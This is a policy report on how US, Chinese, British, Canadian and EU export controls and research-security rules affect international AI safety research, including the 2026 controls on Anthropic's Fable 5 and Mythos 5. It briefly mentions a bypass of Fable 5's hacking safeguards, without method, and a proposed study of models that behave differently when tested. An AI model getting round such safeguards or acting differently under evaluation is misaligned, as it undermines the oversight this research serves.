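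A laboratory that doesn't want to hand over the weights could let the student send prompts to the model instead. The student would then see the model's answers but not its weights or source code, and BIS hasn't traditionally treated that as a release of technology. Prompt access is enough for trying to get past a model's safeguards, but it is much less useful for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings and usually requires the weights.

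### The weight control that BIS never enforced

The control list briefly had an entry for model weights. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly dealt with exports of AI chips. It also required a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer hasn't published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, put the threshold at roughly double the computing operations used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry didn't cover any existing model.

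The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Organizations headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close partners, including the UK and Japan, could receive weights without an individual license if they stored them in a facility that met security requirements. Organizations from anywhere else needed a license, and BIS would presume that it should deny their applications. The UK's AI Security Institute could therefore probably have received an American developer's weights without an individual license, whereas Singapore's AI safety institute would have had to apply for one.

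Inside the United States, the control didn't apply to "permanent regular employees" of companies and other organizations from the favored countries. A foreign engineer with a permanent job at Anthropic wouldn't have needed a license, but the doctoral student in the example probably would have, because a student usually isn't a permanent employee.

The rule did not control open-weight models. A team that further trained one and kept the resulting model private would have needed a license to export it only if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. On chips that cost $2 an hour and perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 2.5 × 10^25 operations would cost about $35 million. Academic safety teams almost never spend close to that much on training.

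Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said stifled innovation, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wouldn't enforce it. The formal rescission came 18 months later in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on AI chips scheduled for publication on November 19. The new rule states that BIS never enforced the earlier one.

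### Anthropic shuts down two models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in hacking. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it could provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, including those working in the United States, but not permanent residents, whom the regulations don't count as foreign persons. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil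 penalties and applied until further notice.

Anthropic had no way to identify and block only its foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

The government had learned of a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

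Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the warning about the bypass came from a researcher at Amazon, through the company's chief executive. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, neither confirmed nor denied this when a House committee asked him in July. He said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI makes such assessments for the department (S&P Global, 2026). Days before the letter, officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its results, so the public can't check that evaluation. Kessler also said that the letter hadn't gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but a letter of this kind doesn't need their approval.

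On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It removed the license requirement when Anthropic provided Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the controls on Fable 5 remained. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking safeguards of the public version, Fable 5. Under the letters' wording, they still needed a license for Fable 5.

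The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

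Other developers noticed, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409, which makes the process sound much less voluntary.

### Is a model "technology", and is using one an export?

BIS often sends American companies private letters like Lutnick's, for example to tell them that they need a license to supply particular Chinese customers with chips or chipmaking equipment. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, yet it applied equally to people outside that group, such as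 a Canadian programmer. It also relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Cremean (2026), a law review article, supports using the 2018 act to control AI but argues that the controls must be narrow.

Lawyers disagree about whether the regulations cover a model itself. Information counts as technology only if someone needs it to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't name one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says this may be the first time the department has treated a model itself as technology, rather than its weights or source code. The regulatory definition does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, well before modern chatbots. The case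 for controlling weights is stronger, and *Harvard Law Review* accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology.

Even if a model counts as technology, using it from another country may not be an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions are still on its website. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks it now.

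The best argument on the other side is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, the distinction between using a model and receiving it starts to look artificial. *Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. The comparison is imperfect because BIS wrote the software exclusion into the rule and has written none for models. It does show that, in the past, being able to extract technology laboriously from a product hasn't been enough to bring that product under the rule.

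Some lawyers think the department had a reasonable case. An article in Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers could count as technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. The letter didn't make this argument, but it may be the one safety testers should worry about most, because their job is to get models to produce dangerous information. If a foreign tester in Boston got a model to explain an unpublished way of producing a listed pathogen, the answer itself could be an unlicensed export, and nobody would know that until it appeared.

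The November 2026 chip rule fits the older view of remote access. It requires licenses for chips in foreign data centers to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power there. BIS may have chosen this method because chips are easier to track, but it would have needed it less if renting a computer remotely were already an export.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that used Fable 5 and had developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The suit ended without a ruling on whether the letter was lawful, so the department can do the same again.

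### China's draft controls

China proposed its own controls four months later. In Announcement No. 48 of October 16, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The announcement excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The public could comment until November 15.

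The licensing rules are still a draft, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the parties, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value. The requirement applies when a Chinese owner transfers technology abroad or licenses it for use there, and when a foreign entity takes over the technology's owner. It also covers exports already under way on October 16.

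An annex sets the technical thresholds. According to Rong (2026) in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model used at least 10^26 training operations, had at least two trillion parameters (individual weights), or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Restricted technology needs an export license. Models trained on what China classes as "core data" would be banned from export altogether.

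Rong names three Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. The controls would affect ERNIE 5.0 most because it is closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The draft would make little practical difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro because DeepSeek has already published its weights.

The ministry's spokesperson said that, under the draft, letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app or a programming interface wouldn't count as exporting the technology, but installing it on a customer's computers abroad generally would (Xie and Huang, 2026, in the state news agency Xinhua). The spokesperson also said companies would get automatic licenses for open-source releases and for joint research that uses foreign resources. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, also reported the automatic licenses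 for future open-source models.

| | US rule of January 2025 | US letter of June 12, 2026 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above 10^26 operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models that meet any one of the three tests, and some others because of their training data |
| Open weights | Exempt | Not an issue, as both models were closed | Exempt if already public; automatic license for new releases |
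| Use over the internet from abroad | Not covered | Required a license | Not covered |
| Foreign colleague inside the country | Covered, except many permanent employees | Required a license | Not among the situations listed for registration |
| Outcome | Never enforced; rescission in November 2026 | Withdrawn on June 30 | Registration in force; licensing still a draft |

The Chinese draft is much more permissive about remote access than Lutnick's letter was. A foreign safety institute could test a restricted Chinese model over the internet without a license, but would probably need one, perhaps granted automatically, to receive the model's weights. The draft could be more troublesome for security research because it would restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI, which both defenders and attackers use.

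### Effects on safety testing and international teams

The June shutdown is the best-documented effect of these controls. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, including any safety researchers who were studying it. An experiment that compares a model's behavior over time can't switch to another model halfway through. But Reuters, Mayer Brown and Reddie don't report that any safety project had to stop, or how many of Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the models they worked on.

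The 2025 US control on model weights can't have blocked any transfer, since BIS never enforced it. In China, according to Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered under the new system and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The account has an obvious reason to report that the process is easy, and two companies' experience in the first week doesn't show how the system will treat a university.

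Harm to joint safety testing is so far only a fear, but a reasonable one. Lutnick's first letter made no exception for allied governments, and most staff at the UK's AI Security Institute are presumably foreign persons under US law. If the letter had stayed in force, the institute would have needed a license even to send Fable 5 a prompt. It is unclear whether the second letter would have helped, since Anthropic described the organizations approved for Mythos 5 as American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The controls could have abruptly halted a joint test of the kind that the two governments' institutes published in 2024.

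Export law does not generally prevent American developers from sharing weights with foreign safety researchers. The control list has no entry for weights, so sending them to a British laboratory probably requires no license. Developers' fear of theft and of losing trade secrets is likely to be the bigger obstacle. But the department has now shown that it can impose a license requirement in a day, without warning or published reasons, and a funder planning a three-year project with foreign partners can't rule out another such requirement.

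Students and staff on visas are the most exposed. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the administration had generally exempted controls on emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on business in the United States. Lutnick's letter instead applied the rule. A laboratory that expects more such letters has a reason to keep foreign students off work with closed models, even if no current rule requires this, and the students might never learn why they didn't get the project.

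A team can reduce its exposure in three ways. The American partner can keep the weights and run tests that foreign colleagues write, which has the same drawbacks as splitting a team by clearance. The team can keep publication vetoes out of its contract, so that at least the results stay outside the regulations. Most simply, it can use an open-weight model, which anyone on the team can download and study in any country, but it then can't study the most capable closed models, which are often the subject of the safety research.

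## Research-security conditions on grants and laboratory access

Members of a research team that takes US federal money have to disclose their foreign ties, and the team can lose the grant over some of them. These research-security conditions apply even when nothing in the project is classified or export-controlled. A team that studies an open-weight model and publishes everything, for example, faces little risk under export law but still has to meet the conditions.

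### Where the conditions come from

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 in January 2021. It directed funding agencies to standardize what they ask applicants about outside positions and funding, and to require a research security program at any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science funding.

The main prohibition comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which bars key staff on a federal research award from belonging to a malign foreign talent recruitment program. Many governments recruit scientists from abroad, usually harmlessly. Under the act, a program is malign if it offers a benefit in return for something improper, such as transferring intellectual property without permission, hiding the arrangement from an employer or signing a contract that is hard to leave, and if its sponsor is in China, Russia, Iran or North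 Korea or is on a Pentagon list. Writing a paper with a colleague in China does not by itself violate the prohibition.

### One application to the National Science Foundation

Suppose a professor asks NSF for money to study whether language models behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. The professor holds an unpaid visiting post at a Chinese university and gets free computing time from a Chinese company. The application goes through roughly five stages:

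1. The professor discloses every current position, paid or unpaid, and every source of research support, including the computing time. A grant from a private AI safety foundation goes on the same form.
2. The professor certifies that they aren't in a malign talent program and have taken research security training. NSF tightened these requirements in late 2025, and NSF (2025) told universities that it would require new certifications with every proposal from December 2.
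3. Outside scientists judge the proposal's merit.
4. NSF staff may review it for security risks.
5. NSF makes the award, asks for more information or safeguards, or refuses.

The review in stage four has a formal version called TRUST. NSF says it covers current appointments, failures to disclose, and foreseeable national security concerns. It began with quantum research in fiscal year 2025, and Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024) reported that AI was among the fields NSF would add next. It is unclear whether NSF has done so. NSF can also assess other proposals, and Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* lists research on critical and emerging technologies among the factors NSF considers.

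The check for national security concerns could matter a lot for AI safety research. A study of how to strip a model's safeguards might worry a reviewer even if nobody on the team had foreign ties. President Reagan's 1985 directive wouldn't stop an agency from refusing the grant, because it doesn't oblige agencies to fund anything.

For the professor's two ties, NSF might currently accept a mitigation plan, such as giving up the computing time. But its planned ban on work with restricted organizations would end this case-by-case approach, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. In a letter of July 8, NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, the agency wrote that mitigation was "not sufficient" for these organizations. If the university and the company are both on its list, the planned ban would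 work like this:

| The professor's foreign tie | Under the planned ban |
|---|---|
| A post at the listed university | Not allowed while the award lasts |
| Computing time from the listed company, even for a separate project | Probably not allowed while the award lasts |
| Work on the NSF project with an employee of either | Not allowed |
| Unfunded work with the university's staff on a separate project | Not covered |
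| A paper written with them before the award | Not covered |
| A Chinese student whom the American university employs | Not covered |

The ban depends on affiliation, not nationality. Universities must find and deal with any prohibited ties before they spend the money, so a cautious university may also discourage work that the ban permits.

NSF's limits on using awards to work with listed organizations could affect AI safety research. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. A year earlier the academy had hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists about the dangers of advanced AI. If NSF's list includes the Entity List, a professor couldn't use an NSF award to write a safety test with the academy's staff, but could still discuss one with them at a conference.

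The ban apparently hasn't taken effect. NSF plans to introduce it with a new grant guide, and the second round of comments on that guide closed on November 27. In December, research groups were still asking NSF to narrow its limits on collaboration, according to McKenzie's *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026).

### Pressure from the Pentagon and the White House

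The Department of War has its own risk matrix for fundamental research. Under the 2026 version, shared papers and patents are useful evidence about a project but not enough on their own to deny funding. The department is stricter about current ties to listed institutions. MeriTalk reported that it published an updated list of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran on July 23.

In August, the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to review their foreign ties, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). Physics World reported that the 30 included Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins, and that the Pentagon hadn't explained its choice. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported that the universities risked losing federal funding. By October, the Pentagon said that all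 30 had cut ties, with more than 80 termination-related actions. That figure doesn't show how many of the actions involved active research projects or whether any concerned AI safety.

A White House proposal would have gone much further. On May 29 the Office of Management and Budget and 41 other agencies proposed new rules for federal grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). One rule would stop researchers from using grant money to collaborate with a wide range of countries, unless a law or a political appointee allowed it. It would cover multinational projects, so a federally funded team might have to leave a joint safety project if even one Chinese researcher joined.

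The list of countries might include allies. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Cole Donovan of the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, who pointed out that recent US chip restrictions had applied to 17 EU countries. The group also argued that funded research would lose its exclusion from export controls under the rule. This seems doubtful because the exclusion in the Commerce Department's regulations depends on freedom to publish, not on who takes part.

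In September Congress barred OMB from finalizing its proposed grants rule through December 11, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a biologists' association. FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) notes that NSF received more than 3,000 comments on its own draft guide and removed the language that followed OMB's proposal. NSF kept the planned ban on restricted organizations.

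Congress has also considered stricter laws. The House attached the SAFE Research Act to its fiscal 2026 defense bill. According to COSSA's *Research Community Responds to SAFE Research Act*, universities and researchers would have had to cut ties with "hostile foreign entities" for at least five years before they could get federal money. The AAU, an association of research universities, reported that negotiators left the act out of the final bill.

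### Access to the national laboratories

Foreign researchers who want to do unclassified work at a national laboratory go through a separate check. The Department of Energy's March 31 order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), covers visits and remote access to the department's information.

The order's strictest rule carries out a law from December 2024. Citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not enter the nonpublic parts of Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia unless the energy secretary or the head of NNSA grants a waiver and certifies to Congress that the visit is in the national security interest. The law exempts permanent residents, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal statutes, but the order's paragraph on the ban doesn't mention them. When the ban began in April 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory withdrew physical and computer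 access from people it had already approved, according to its *Communication to the LANSCE User Community*.

At the other laboratories, access depends largely on the department's Science and Technology Risk Matrix, which identifies emerging technologies that officials want to protect but that classification and export controls don't cover. A national of a "country of risk", such as China, who wants access to a restricted technology needs an extra counterintelligence check and an under secretary's approval. The order doesn't name the technologies, so AI researchers can't tell from it whether they need this approval.

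The order also uses an unusually broad definition of nationality. A person born in China who is now a Canadian citizen counts as a national of a country of risk, whereas US export law would normally treat them as Canadian. US citizens are exempt wherever they were born.

Approvals last up to four years, or up to two if the person is from a sensitive country or the subject is sensitive. The department recommends submitting requests that need a background check at least 45 days in advance. A safety researcher who wanted to examine a new model in its first month would have to apply before its release.

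Researchers who visit to use certain scientific facilities don't need the matrix review, unless the facility is at a weapons laboratory. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer is part of an exempt facility, so a foreign team could probably test an open-weight model on it with fewer checks.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. The paperwork is growing even for allies. Since September, Berkeley Lab has had to process visitors from countries that aren't on the department's sensitive list. The U.S. Senate's proposed *GATE Act of 2025* (2025) would extend the weapons laboratories' ban to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the countries the ban covers.

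### Confusion at NIST

Limits at NIST could affect AI safety testing more directly, because CAISI is part of NIST. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported in February that NIST was limiting foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to three years. Since a science doctorate usually takes at least five, the cap would have stopped most of the graduate students from finishing one there.

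NIST hadn't published the policy. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) demanded an explanation but got no reply by their deadline. The Boulder Reporting Lab reported that the acting director emailed researchers on March 6 to say there was no explicit ban on any nationality and no mandated time limit. This looks like a retreat, but without a written policy it's hard to know whether managers are still applying an informal limit.

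Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* reports that NIST has about 3,360 employees and 4,140 visiting associates at its two sites, and that NIST researchers estimate several hundred of these people aren't US citizens. The estimate doesn't show how many, if any, work with CAISI.

### British and Canadian rules

The UK vets many foreign students and researchers before they get a visa, whoever funds their research. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, most foreign nationals need a certificate for postgraduate study or research in subjects that could help someone develop advanced military technology or weapons of mass destruction. These subjects include AI and computer science. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries are exempt. For example, an Indian citizen would need a certificate to join a London group studying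 deceptive models, but an American would not.

The *Guardian* reported in 2023 that the Foreign Office had refused 1,104 scientists and postgraduates in 2022, up from 13 in 2016. Part of the increase presumably came from extending the scheme to researchers in 2021. The totals don't show how many refusals concerned AI.

Canada screens researchers by affiliation instead of citizenship. Since May 2024, its Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern has applied to federal grants that aim to advance any of 11 groups of technologies. One group, "Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Technology", includes machine learning and language processing. Researchers named on such a grant must confirm that they have no current affiliation with, or support from, about 100 listed organizations in China, Russia and Iran.

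Under the Canadian policy, a professor with a visiting post at a listed university would have to give it up before applying. The policy covers research that advances AI, but not research that only uses it in another field. A new way to train honest models clearly advances machine learning, but it is less clear whether a study that only counts how often existing models lie does so. NSF's planned ban avoids this question because it covers every field.

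### What the known cases show

In the clearest recent case of AI theft, a federal jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about Google's AI systems. Ding had copied thousands of pages while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The threat is real, but conditions on university grants wouldn't have stopped this theft because it happened at a company.

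University cases have mostly been about undisclosed ties. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was meant to catch economic spies, but prosecutors also charged academics. *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases in 2021, of which 23 concerned research integrity, mainly failures to disclose. Only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, partly because many were abroad. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his part in a Chinese talent program, but prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer.

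Universities acted against more people than the courts did. *Science* reported in 2023 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 103 of whom lost their jobs. These numbers suggest that undisclosed ties were a real problem in biomedicine, though losing a job isn't proof of wrongdoing, let alone theft. They also give little indication of what a foreign government gained. A spy has little reason to steal an AI safety result that researchers are about to post online, but more reason to steal unreleased weights and unpublished attack methods.

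### What the rules may have cost

The best-known survey, *Caught in the crossfire* (2023) by Yu Xie and colleagues, covered 1,304 American faculty members of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. People with strong fears may have been more likely to respond, and those who thought about leaving may never do so. But if even a small part of the reported reluctance to apply is real, the government is losing applicants who have broken no rule.

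Studies of careers and publications find smaller effects. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Robert Flynn and colleagues, 2024) uses CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others as tensions with China grew. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral program. Hostility toward China also seemed to reduce the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2% to 6%.

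Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied the NIH investigations using publications by over 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially after the researchers accounted for the papers' impact. The comparison is useful because both groups had foreign collaborators, but it can't fully separate the effect of the investigations from other things that affected work with China, including the pandemic.

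These results probably apply only partly to AI safety. Life scientists often need shared samples and laboratories, while AI researchers on different continents can work on the same public model. But AI safety is a small field that recruits from computer science, where foreign students earn a large share of American doctorates, so losing a few people could matter more. The studies mostly cover the years before the CHIPS Act's ban and the current disclosure forms, and they can't measure the effects of rules from 2025 and 2026.

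NSF's $300,000 project *Securing AI Research* may provide better evidence about the threat. It aims to classify dangers to AI research, including foreign interference, partly by analyzing real incidents. To study the harm done by research-security conditions in the same way, researchers would have to find the AI safety collaborations that universities refused or never proposed, which leave much less of a record.

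## Security scrutiny of AI projects in EU research funding

US agencies mostly check who is on a research team and which foreign organizations they have ties to. The European Union also checks what a project will produce, and it can require the team to keep some results secret as a condition of funding. It asks about security risks in every application to Horizon Europe, its 2021–2027 research program, which has about €86 billion for civil research. Article 20 of the program's regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), covers security.

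### From application to grant

Under the previous program, officials checked only proposals on topics that they had flagged as security-sensitive, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Security Scrutiny*. Now all applicants answer security questions. Misiak (2026), in *Security Appraisal*, a presentation from the European Commission's home affairs department, describes the process, which goes roughly like this:

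1. **Self-assessment.** Under Article 20(2), applicants identify any security issues and explain how they will handle them. They fill in a table of yes-or-no questions, which Horizonte Europa (2023) groups under classified information and non-EU participants, possible misuse of the results, and national security restrictions or other concerns. Applicants on flagged topics also write a longer security section.
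2. **Screening.** Officials check proposals on unflagged topics for likely security problems. Proposals on flagged topics skip this step.
3. **Scrutiny.** Under Article 20(3), the Commission examines the flagged proposals, and any others that screening picked out, with help from national security experts. According to *Security Appraisal Procedure* (2025), it does so only for proposals that scored above the quality threshold and that it is considering for funding.
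4. **Outcome.** The Commission clears the proposal, attaches conditions or refuses to fund it.

The conditions mostly concern deliverables, which are the reports, datasets and other outputs a project owes the Commission. Officials can classify a deliverable or limit who may read it. They can also require the team to appoint a security officer or set up a security advisory board. These conditions become part of the grant agreement, so a team that ignores them breaks its contract. Under Article 20(8), the Commission may also end a project at any time for breaking the security rules.

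The Commission refuses a proposal if the information involved is too sensitive, or if the applicants lack the skills or authorization to protect it. A good AI safety team without a secure room could therefore lose a grant to a less expert team that has one.

Most topics in the program's civil security section are flagged, but that section has only about 1.5% of the civil budget. The section for digital technology, industry and space has ten times as much and is a more likely source of AI funding. For many AI projects, security scrutiny therefore probably depends on self-assessment and screening. A team that builds a general test of programming ability might honestly answer "no" to the question about misuse, even if the same test could help someone train a model to hack. Misiak gives no figures for how many proposals the experts examine, change or refuse, so it's hard to judge how often screening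 catches such cases.

### What a project may classify

The EU has four levels of classified information, one more than the United States. Horizon Europe can fund work at three of them.

| EU level | What a leak could do | Can Horizon Europe fund it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restreint UE/EU Restricted | Disadvantage the EU or its members | Yes |
| Confidentiel UE/EU Confidential | Harm their essential interests | Yes |
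| Secret UE/EU Secret | Seriously harm their essential interests | Yes |
| Très Secret UE/EU Top Secret | Cause them exceptionally grave harm | No |

Article 20(5) requires participants to prove that they have any necessary personal or facility clearances before the classified activities start. National authorities grant these clearances. People who handle only Restricted information normally must be briefed and have a need to know, but do not require a personal clearance.

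A deliverable can also be "sensitive for security reasons" without being classified. Only the consortium, the Commission and approved people with a need to know may see it. Misiak's examples include weaknesses in critical infrastructure and police methods for countering terrorism. The course outline *Security Appraisal Process Stakeholder Training* (2024) covers errors in past projects and how to tell sensitive information from classified information, which suggests that applicants find the distinction difficult.

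The EU's category for restricted but unclassified results is useful for AI tests that are too dangerous to post online but don't contain state secrets. It also lets officials restrict a university's results without meeting the standard for classification. Under President Reagan's 1985 directive, US agencies generally can't restrict fundamental research in this way.

### Civil use, foreign partners and ethics

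Three other rules are easy to confuse with the security appraisal:

| Rule | What officials ask | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Civil focus, Article 7(1) | Is the project aimed only at civil uses? | The whole civil program, with a recent exception for some companies |
| Limits on participation, Article 22(5) | Where is each organization based, and who controls it? | Only calls that include such a limit |
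| Ethics check, Article 19 | Does the project respect ethical principles and people's rights, and could someone misuse its results? | All projects |
| Security appraisal, Article 20 | Could the results help criminals or terrorists, and does the project involve classified information? | All projects |

The civil-only rule concerns a project's purpose, so it doesn't exclude a technology just because an army might later use it. A team could use a grant to build a hacking test that helps hospitals choose safer software, even if a military cyber unit might also find the test useful, but it couldn't use the grant to design the test for that unit. A civil project can still be classified, for example because it studies how terrorists might attack an airport. The EU pays for defense research from a separate budget of about €9.5 billion, and Article 7(1) forbids transfers between the civil and defense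 budgets.

Under Article 22(1), organizations from anywhere in the world can normally take part, but Article 23 generally reserves funding for those in EU member states and associated countries, which have agreements to join the program. The UK is associated, but the United States isn't, so an American university usually has to cover its own costs unless the Commission considers its participation essential.

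Article 22(5) allows stricter limits on participation where the EU's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security" are at stake. A call can admit only organizations based in EU countries, or in EU and other named countries. For exceptional reasons, it can also exclude EU-based organizations controlled by a non-associated country or by a company from one. This could matter a great deal for AI because most of the leading developers are American. A call with this limit could exclude the Paris office of an American AI company.

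When negotiators added the limit on foreign control in 2020, Czechia, Finland, France, Ireland, Lithuania and Sweden entered scrutiny reservations, according to a Council of the EU document (2020). Governments use these when they want more time to study a text, so the reservations don't show that all six opposed the limit.

Article 22(5) applies to organizations, unlike the Pentagon's and NSF's reviews of researchers' foreign ties. Employing a Chinese citizen doesn't make a Dutch university ineligible, though the employee might be unable to see a classified deliverable.

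The ethics check overlaps most with the security appraisal, because both cover misuse. Slides by Fernandez-Ranada (2025) present potential misuse as relevant to every other issue in the ethics review. But ethics experts also look at privacy, consent, discrimination and the environment. An experiment in which an AI secretly tries to change people's political views would raise serious ethical questions and perhaps no security ones, while a list of unrepaired flaws in a power grid would mainly be a security problem. The Commission must reject a proposal that fails the ethics requirements (Article 19(6)), but it may decide whether to reject one that breaks the security rules (Article 20(8)).

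### A test set for AI-assisted hacking

Suppose a Dutch university, a German security company and an Estonian grid operator want to test how well AI agents can break into power-grid software. An American university with experience of such tests wants to join. The three European partners meet the usual minimum for a consortium on their own, which is one organization from an EU country and two from other EU or associated countries.

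The partners should read the call's conditions before they start writing. If the call uses Article 22(5) to admit only organizations from EU and associated countries, the American university can't take part. If the call also limits foreign control, the German company could be excluded because it has an American parent. Without such limits, both can join, though the American university will probably have to cover its own costs.

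In the self-assessment, the consortium should declare that criminals could misuse the results and that the project may produce classified information with a non-EU partner. *Measures concerning security sensitive or classified content*, from the EU agency HaDEA, warns that proposals should never contain classified information, so the consortium must describe the grid's weaknesses only in general terms. It must also describe the risk of misuse separately in the ethics form. For work in the United States, it must confirm that an EU country would have allowed that work.

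If the topic is flagged, the consortium also completes the security section. In the 2022 version of the form, *EU Grants* (2022), it must list each sensitive deliverable, the partner in charge, the production date and who may have access. The consortium can change these arrangements only with the Commission's prior written approval. This could be inconvenient if, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute asked halfway through the project to use the test.

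The experts might then treat the deliverables like this:

| Deliverable | Likely treatment | Could the American university see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software for running the tests, with an invented power grid | Public | Yes |
| A paper with overall scores | Public, perhaps with some details removed | Yes |
| Tasks with working attacks on widely used software | Sensitive for security reasons | Yes, if the access list includes it |
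| Tasks based on unrepaired flaws in the Estonian grid | Restricted or Confidential | Only under the rules for classified information |

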